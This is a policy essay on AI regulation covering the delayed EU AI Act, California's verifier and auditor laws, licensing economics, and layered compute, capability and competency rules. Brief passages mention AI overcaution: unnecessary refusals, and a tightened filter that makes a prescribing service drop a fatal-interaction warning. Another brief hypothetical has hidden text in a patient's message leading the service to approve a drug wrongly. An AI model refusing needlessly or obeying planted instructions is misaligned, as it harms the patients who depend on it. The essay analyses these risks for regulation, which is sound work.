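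Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but it leaves a company to judge a product it wants to sell. The Act partly makes up for this with checks after the sale. Providers have to collect data on how their systems perform and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. National authorities can demand documents and order a system off the market, and financial supervisors generally do this for banks. The maximum fine for most breaches is the same as under the rules for general-purpose models, except that small companies face the lower of the two limits. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most 3% of turnover, or €60,000.

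### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Less than a month before the first date, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of one year.

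The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets broad requirements and relies on European standards bodies to fill in the detail. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. Without the standards, each provider would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

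The European Commission first proposed that the rules start once the standards and other support were available. The final law uses fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that this gives businesses more certainty, but that the deadlines will apply even if the standards are late again. Fixed dates were probably the better choice, because companies' own experts help write the standards, and a deadline that depended on their progress would have rewarded delay.

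The Commission still has to publish guidance on the high-risk requirements, and member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up sandboxes where companies can test systems under supervision, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A grace period exempts most systems sold before the new dates until their design changes significantly. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years, depending on how regulators treat its updates.

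### Regulators that companies hire

The EU's trouble with standards illustrates the problem that *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) addresses. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves make decisions about public values that voters never approved. They propose that the government choose the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license private regulators to achieve it.

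Each company would have to hire a licensed private regulator but could choose which one. A private regulator of driverless cars might require access to data from the vehicles and use machine learning to find risky behaviour. It could set rules for its clients and fine them. Regulators would compete on price and convenience, but not by lowering safety, because the government would measure the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will attract investment in better ways of overseeing AI.

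Outcome targets work best when the outcomes are common. A government could compare the accident rates of two regulators' clients within months, but it would learn much less about how well each regulator protects against catastrophes. Suppose companies under a lax regulator have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a careful one have a 0.1% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 95% under the lax regulator and 99.5% under the careful one, so a clean record would hardly help the government tell them apart. For such risks, the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires the technical knowledge it had hoped to do without.

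The non-profit Fathom promotes a milder version in *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate*. The government would again set goals and license private experts, called independent verification organizations, but AI companies could decide whether to use them. A company that passed would get a seal of approval, and a state might give it some protection from lawsuits. Fathom compares the verifiers to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested household products such as smoke alarms. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a smoke alarm, unlike many AI systems, has one job and doesn't change after the test.

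### What California signed

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 along with its companion bill, AB 1405. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, but the signed text does less than that suggests.

Under SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become an independent verification organization. It must write criteria for expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending verifiers for reasons such as misrepresenting their findings. Verifiers must describe their methods in annual reports to the agency and the legislature. The law doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

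According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill as it stood in July would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards for AI systems, one for complying with state law and a stricter one for exceeding it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The signed law drops the commission and the two levels. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The change answers the Chamber's objection, but it also removes the duty to write standards for AI systems, which was the part of the bill closest to a competency standard.

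AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign an audit to anyone who worked on its subject for the same company in the previous 12 months. They have to keep their evidence for ten years and tell the client what they couldn't assess. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

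The final, signed text is weaker than earlier drafts on auditors' future employment. The drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final text forbids them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a client later still has a reason to be lenient.

Registration also doesn't test an auditor's skill. An auditor supplies its contact details, qualifications, methods and a description of up to 500 words, and the state publishes them with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditor. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could confirm that a medical chatbot's maker had every required procedure without measuring how often the chatbot gave bad advice.

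| | Hadfield and Clark | Fathom | California's signed laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal for AI systems? | The government | The government | Nobody has to set one |
| Must companies use a verifier? | Yes | No | No |
| What does a company gain? | Permission to operate | A seal, and perhaps protection in court | Evidence that a court may consider |

California has therefore begun to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. That order makes some sense, since requiring companies to hire an auditor would achieve little if anybody could claim to be one. But few companies may hire one unless another law requires audits or customers demand them.

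### Can a company's own contractor be a strict judge?

Stout made two main objections to independent verification before California passed its laws. The first was that verifiers depend on fees from the companies they assess, as credit-rating agencies do. Those agencies gave their highest ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The second was that a verifier needs a licence, access to companies' systems, and the authority to compel disclosure and to suspend or revoke certificates to do its job. He concluded that the model reorganises state oversight around new intermediaries instead of replacing it.

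Suppose a verifier earns $1 million from a client that will leave if its product fails verification, and would lose business worth $20 million if the state revoked its licence. The verifier could expect to profit from passing a bad product whenever the chance of losing its licence over it was below 5%. Concern for its reputation or other motives might keep it honest, but the state would be unwise to rely on them.

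Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the rating agencies, but they blame the agencies' errors on weak oversight. The agencies had protection from liability, and no government body formally supervised them. Hadfield and Clark make a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people after the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the safety work to Boeing's own staff. They write that the administration's supervision was badly underfunded.

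An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' payment and oversight both matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes auditors whom factories chose and paid to measure their pollution. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

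The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's safety. But a state could copy the method for a competency test by assigning verifiers and retesting a random sample of certified systems. California's law does neither. It lets companies choose and pay their verifiers at market rates, and forbids only payments that depend on the result. A verifier that fails a client would still be paid, but the client might not hire it again the next year.

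Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list other ways to pay auditors, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They like the first two because insurers and regulators care more about accuracy than about satisfying the client. They don't recommend any one option, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

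Supporters largely accept Stout's other objection. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that only a government can set universal minimum standards, decide who is liable, and license the verifiers or withdraw their licences. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so this is close to the official reply. The article's model is American stockbroking, where a federal agency supervises a private body that oversees thousands of firms. The remaining disagreement is about whether the arrangement saves the government any work. Hadfield and Clark think it could, because officials would watch perhaps 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

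That saving depends on having many companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition among verifiers would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI, because each verifier needs several clients and must be able to survive losing one. Private verification therefore suits hiring software, which many firms sell, better than the most advanced general-purpose models. Verifiers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI at the start of 2026.

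Hadfield and Freedman expect lawsuits and insurance to create demand for verification. A bill in Ohio would let a court presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under California's law, an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't decide it. The Ohio rule would give companies a stronger reason to hire verifiers, but it would also make a lax verifier more harmful, since victims of a bad product would have to prove that the developer was careless despite the verifier's approval. California's version seems wiser until verifiers have a record that courts can examine.

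### The chatbot that doesn't claim to practise

All four enforcers can more easily deal with a product sold for a particular job. A general chatbot may do the work of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser without being sold for that purpose. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in 10,000 received dangerous advice, that would be 23,000 people a week. OpenAI's terms forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved, but many users probably haven't read them.

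Several states have banned the clearest abuses:

- A California law in force since January 2026 (AB 489) forbids AI products and their advertising to imply that a licensed health professional is giving the care. The health boards can enforce it.
- Illinois has barred companies since August 2025 from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.
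- Nevada forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental or behavioural health care, with penalties of up to $15,000.

The best-known enforcement so far has relied on older consumer law. In 2024 DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint alleging that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order bars DoNotPay from making such claims without evidence. This is a competency standard of a sort, but it applies only because the company advertised its chatbot as a lawyer. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that, he said, posed as mental-health tools.

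A ban on false claims doesn't cover a chatbot that says it isn't a doctor and then suggests a dose. Lawmakers could try to ban the advice itself, but they would struggle to define it. Professional rules have traditionally distinguished between general information, which anyone may publish, and advice about one person's situation. In 1985, for example, the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser, because every reader got the same text. A chatbot can give general information in one sentence and apply it to the user's own savings in the next.

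Free-speech law is another obstacle in the United States. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less constitutional protection. States can still punish fraud and regulate medical treatment, but a broad ban on software that answers legal or medical questions would probably face a challenge.

A broad ban would also hurt people who can't get advice elsewhere. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer may do better with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time than with no help, but may do worse if a wrong answer causes them to miss a court date. Whether a chatbot helps on balance depends on how good its advice is, so setting a standard for the advice makes more sense than forbidding it.

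The EU decides whether a use is high-risk mainly by the purpose the provider intends. A company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties that come with it. But the rule doesn't fit a person who asks the same chatbot for help at home, since neither she nor the developer has declared a purpose. A law could instead go by how people actually use the chatbot. For example, it could require a developer to meet a minimum standard once a million people a month ask its chatbot about their health. The developer would have to show that the chatbot recognises emergencies, asks for important missing facts, and refers people to a professional when necessary, but not that it is as good as a doctor. A consumer regulator could set the error limits and pay private verifiers to test whether chatbots meet them.

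The developer would have to estimate how people use its product without reading more private conversations than necessary. The standard would also have to limit unnecessary refusals, as a triage standard limits referrals to a nurse.

### When nobody runs the service

Even this approach needs a company to hold responsible, and there is none when someone runs a downloaded copy of an openly released model at home. Enforcers can still reach businesses that build on such a model. If a company in Illinois sells an AI therapist, the state can fine it whether the underlying model is closed or openly released. Enforcers can also find these businesses through their advertising and app store listings. Most people use a convenient service instead of running their own model, so rules for services would cover much of the public, just as pharmacy rules do even though some people buy drugs elsewhere.

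In most of the remaining cases, people are seeking advice for themselves. Governments don't usually stop adults from following a bad medical book at home, and they have little reason to treat a private copy of a model more harshly. The case for intervening is stronger when someone uses the copy to make decisions about others, such as a landlord screening tenants. Governments can hold the landlord responsible, although a rejected applicant may never learn that AI was involved.

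### What licensing costs

Economists have long suspected that licensing protects the people who hold licences. Rebecca Allensworth (2017), a law professor, surveyed American licensing boards and found that the law required about 85% of them to have a majority of practitioners. Such boards can limit competition. In the best-known example, North Carolina's dentists tried to stop other people from whitening teeth.

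The same state's bar and LegalZoom, whose software helps people fill in legal forms, spent years disputing whether the company was practising law without a licence. They settled in 2015, a few months after the dentists lost in the Supreme Court. LegalZoom could continue if a local lawyer reviewed its templates and it told customers that the forms didn't replace a lawyer's advice. Those conditions protected the public without banning the product, and the bar could have proposed them much earlier.

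Broader studies also find drawbacks to licensing. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some US states license and others don't, and estimated that licensing raised wages, reduced employment, and lowered the total value workers and consumers gained from the occupation by about 12%. Customers seemed to value licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the higher prices they paid. Farronato and colleagues (2020) studied a website for hiring home-repair workers. Customers gave more weight to prices and reviews than to licences, and stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

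These studies are about people, and the results may not carry over to AI. Much of the burden of licensing people is the years of training that each new worker has to repeat, whereas a developer could test a system once and then run a million copies. Customer satisfaction is also a poor guide to the value of licensing where errors stay hidden, since customers can judge a painted wall more easily than legal advice. The evidence supports taking control of the test away from practitioners more than it supports having no test.

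The main difficulty for small firms is the fixed cost. A test with 3,000 paid sessions might cost $60,000, which is $60 per customer for a service with 1,000 customers and less than a cent per customer for one with 10 million. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might cancel a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit.

The auditors face fixed costs too. *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reports an estimate that the state would spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the scheme. The signed law lets the state charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and split that estimated cost equally, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which might drive out the small specialist groups that the scheme needs. The state could avoid this by basing fees on revenue or paying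 part of the cost itself.

Voluntary certification is less of a burden than licensing because people can still choose an uncertified product. It works well enough for a tool that helps someone plan a household budget, since the user can check the sums and bears most of the loss from a mistake. It doesn't protect job applicants or borrowers, because the employer or bank chooses the system and they suffer from its mistakes. A government would need to make the test compulsory for those uses, and it could limit the burden on developers by paying for a shared set of test cases.

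## How could compute and competency rules work together?

A government could use both kinds of rule in layers. Training compute would determine which models to examine, because a regulator can learn it before a model exists. Dangerous-capability tests would determine which safeguards those models need, and competency standards would govern each job that a finished system does. For example, a competency test can show whether a prescribing service chooses safe doses, which can't be judged from training compute. A separate capability test would still be needed to show whether the model inside the service could help someone break into a hospital's computers.

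### From a compute filter to a licence for one job

An early proposal, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), would use compute only as a first filter and base decisions about safeguards mainly on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add protection before going further. For example, a threshold might be the ability to attack a company's network without human help.

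Someone has to decide where that level lies. Koessler and colleagues would start from a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures serious enough to prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Suppose a government decided that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack on the power grid. If 20 groups want to attack it and each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, the total chance is about 0.2% a year. A model that raised each group's chance by half would reach that limit. Analysts would then work out which skills could give attackers that much help and set the capability threshold at that level.

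Every figure in that calculation is a guess, though. With 60 groups instead of 20, an increase of one-sixth would reach the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also think governments have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Competency standards are the last part of the design, and they apply however little compute went into a model. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that laws on frontier models and laws on how people use AI should stay separate but refer to each other where that helps.

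Each layer addresses different dangers. A compute filter gives a regulator time to prepare for a model that nobody has tested. Dangerous-capability tests, and the safeguards based on them, address criminal misuse and accidents at the developer. Competency standards address bad service, such as recommending unsafe doses, which can come from a model that would be useless to an attacker.

### Rivals to training compute as the first filter

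A government could regulate companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any developer that spends more than, as an illustrative figure, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model, even if each small model stays below the compute threshold.

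Regulating the company also avoids some questions about definitions. If a covered model discovers a better design, and the developer uses it to train a successor with much less compute, a compute rule has to specify whether the successor is covered, while a company rule covers both models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also have developers report at regular intervals and before any major decision, instead of each time they release a "new" model.

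A developer might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that few firms could plausibly be at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, computing work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $110 million in two years, so a company could copy a dangerous capability while spending far less than the threshold.

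*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) warns against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. A rule based on size could miss a fairly small firm that builds an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research would exclude the retailer but could still miss a firm like DeepSeek.

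Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, define frontier models based on dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. She notes that Grok 3, the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, appeared in February 2025, and that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

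The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, accepts that capability thresholds are more directly linked to hazards than compute is, although they may miss how people use a model after release. But the government would still need a way to choose which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. Capability therefore works better as the second step than as the first.

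Bommasani and colleagues compare triggers by when a developer knows the result, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) add four tests, including how closely a trigger matches the risk and how hard it is to evade.

| Trigger | How well it tracks risk | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check it? | Who bears the burden |
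|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly; it can miss distilled and reasoning models | Before training | In principle, from data-centre records | Developers of large models |
| Company's AI spending | Loosely, but the duties can cover all its work | When it sets its budget | Yes, from its accounts, if the law defines AI spending clearly | A few rich companies |
| Measured capability | Most closely, if the tests are good | During or after training | Yes, with enough access to the model | Every developer that has to test |
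| Number of users | Well for common harms, badly for secret or internal use | After release | Partly; nobody can count users of downloaded copies | Popular services |

Without outside checks, companies may decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. New York City requires audits of some hiring software but leaves employers to judge whether their software is covered. Wright and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have been required to publish one, but the public can't tell which.

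A law can also combine a compute rule and a capability rule, applying when a model meets either one or only when it meets both. Suppose each rule misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. An "either" law would miss 4% of dangerous models and wrongly cover 19% of harmless ones, while a "both" law would miss 36% and wrongly cover 1%. "Either" therefore suits light duties, such as notifying the government, and "both" suits burdensome duties that do little good if the model is harmless. In practice, the two rules would often miss the same models, so an "either" law would catch fewer dangerous models than this example suggests.

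Existing laws combine compute with other criteria. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have both a large model and large revenues. The EU allows its regulators to consider evidence besides compute, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model that no numerical threshold covers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes assigning each system to the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use or stated purpose. Training compute could raise a system's tier but not lower it.

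Weil and colleagues recommend pairing compute with capability tests and letting a competent agency update both. To reassure legislators who fear that an agency would extend its reach, the law could restrict the updated rules to the most advanced models and those that substantially increase a named risk. Weil and colleagues also suggest exemptions, such as one for a model that has been in use for months without contributing to that risk.

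The most practical first filter for now is probably one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrids, in which the law covers a whole company once it trains one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The company would know in advance that it was covered, and its duties could extend to small models, internal experiments and security. Lawmakers could add a spending threshold as an alternative trigger, to cover a company that reaches the frontier without a very large training run.

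### One large model and one small one

Suppose a California company with large revenues and European customers trains a general model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times California's threshold and 30 times the EU's. The company uses the model internally to write software and then releases it. A second company builds it into a prescribing service. A medical software firm trains a separate model using 10²³ FLOP, one three-thousandth as much, to sort patients arriving at emergency departments by urgency.

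| Stage | Duties in a layered design | Main gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, before training | The developer notifies the regulator and submits a safety plan | The EU requires notice, but neither the EU nor California requires permission |
| Large model, inside the developer | The developer tests for dangerous capabilities, then isolates and monitors the model as the results require | The developer largely chooses its own tests and controls |
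| Large model, at release | The developer adds the safeguards required for each capability threshold the model has crossed | US law sets no such thresholds |
| Large model, in the prescribing service | The service passes a competency test, works under review and reports errors | Utah supervises a few pilots but has no general standard |
| Small model, during training | None | A dangerous specialised model of the same size would also escape notice |
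| Small model, in the hospital | The firm proves that the system rarely misses emergencies, and the hospital monitors it | The EU's duties haven't started and set no numerical limit |

The safety plan could become more demanding over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that developers might eventually have to make a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do before they build a plant. Regulators might later decide whether each run may start and, after independent tests, whether the developer may release the model.

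Internal use may be the riskiest stage, since few outsiders can see it. California requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives officials some warning but doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. The EU's AI Act can also apply to internal use, but *Beyond Training* finds that the Act's duties at this stage remain undeveloped.

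At release, much depends on who defines a dangerous capability. OpenAI's safety framework defines "High" capabilities as those that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capabilities as those that open a new route with no ready precedent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because an internal group approves them. A regulator could keep much of the framework but approve the risk models itself, so that a developer under commercial pressure couldn't quietly raise the threshold for High.

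The prescribing company would take over few of the developer's duties. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, the company would become the provider of a general-purpose model only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to modify the model, far more than any ordinary medical product needs. The developer would therefore remain responsible for the general model, while the prescribing company would have to show that its service is competent.

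The model developer and the product maker still need to communicate. Suppose the developer tightens a filter against questions about poisons, and the product maker's service then stops warning patients about a fatal combination of drugs. The change makes the model harder to misuse but the service less competent. Any rule that gives product makers notice of model changes and time to retest should therefore cover safety updates too.

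The small model would need neither a safety plan nor tests of whether it can help with weapons, but it could still do a lot of harm. If ten hospitals each receive 200 emergency patients a day and 5% of them need immediate care, the system has to recognise 100 urgent cases a day. If it missed 3% of those, three people a day would be left waiting when they shouldn't be. The firm should therefore face a demanding competency test, even though its model is tiny by current standards.

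Another model trained on 10²³ FLOP might design proteins or viruses. Brundage and colleagues note that a specialised system can have dangerous abilities even if it scores poorly on general tests, and they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. Biden's executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but most current compute laws have no equivalent. Restoring it would alert regulators to such models without affecting the triage firm.

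### Duplicate duties, weak tests and gaps between layers

Companies may object that layered rules would regulate them twice. In the example, most duties fall on different companies for different reasons, much as a carmaker must build safe brakes and a taxi driver must pass a test. A company that trains a model and also runs a medical service would face both sets of duties. It could give both regulators the same test results where their questions overlap, but results showing that a model can't design a weapon wouldn't help a medical board judge the doses it recommends.

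The burden of the use layer is a more serious worry because it could fall on almost every business. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It covered AI that materially affects access to a job. Since a social network's algorithm chooses who sees a job advertisement, a company might have had to write an impact assessment to post one. Competency standards can avoid this if legislators apply them to a short list of jobs where errors do serious harm, rather than to every decision that software influences.

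Dangerous-capability tests may also be too immature for laws to rely on. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside testers usually had a few weeks at most, and often only days, to examine a model, while certification in aviation takes months. Testers rarely saw a model's internal workings or training data. They also used different scoring methods and often didn't say what result would count as a failure. The worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, since a more skilled attacker might get further.

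Suppose regulators test 200 models, of which 20 have a dangerous capability. If the test detects the capability 70% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other models, it will flag 14 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. It will clear the other 177, six of which are dangerous. A positive result is therefore a good reason to require temporary safeguards and a second test, but too weak to justify a permanent ban. A clean result cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3%, which is useful but doesn't justify dropping every other precaution.

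Tests of this quality can support some legal duties but not others. A law could require developers to run them, give outsiders access and publish the methods, while using compute or spending to decide who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to make coverage depend on tests whose meaning experts still dispute, though they would cautiously consider a separate trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. Legislators would also have to fund more testers. If each test took ten people four weeks, 200 tests would occupy about 170 people for a year, a large share of the few hundred who do this work today.

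Layered checks can also create false confidence. If a compute filter, a capability test and a competency test each had a 10% chance of missing the same faulty model, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. But all three may rely on information from the developer. If that information were misleading in 5% of cases, and misled all three, the combined failure rate would be at least 5%, or about 50 times as high. Ansari found that regulators depend on developers to disclose their training runs, so independent records from cloud companies would help, even if they only confirmed what most developers had already reported.

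Similarly, a medical board might assume that the AI regulator has checked the underlying model, while the AI regulator assumes that the board will catch any medical errors. *Beyond Training* finds that the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave responsibility for harm after release largely unresolved. A law could reduce this danger by making a named agency responsible for each known risk and requiring that agency to state in writing which checks it relies on others to make.

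New faults will still appear that nobody is responsible for. Bommasani and colleagues propose requiring developers to report harmful incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and having the government pass the reports to agencies with authority in the relevant field. If hidden text in a patient's message caused the prescribing service to wrongly approve a drug, the medical board would need to know, and so would the regulators of banks that use the same model. Reporting won't reveal every fault, since Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that many people fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. Agencies would also need to inspect services, including those that report no problems.
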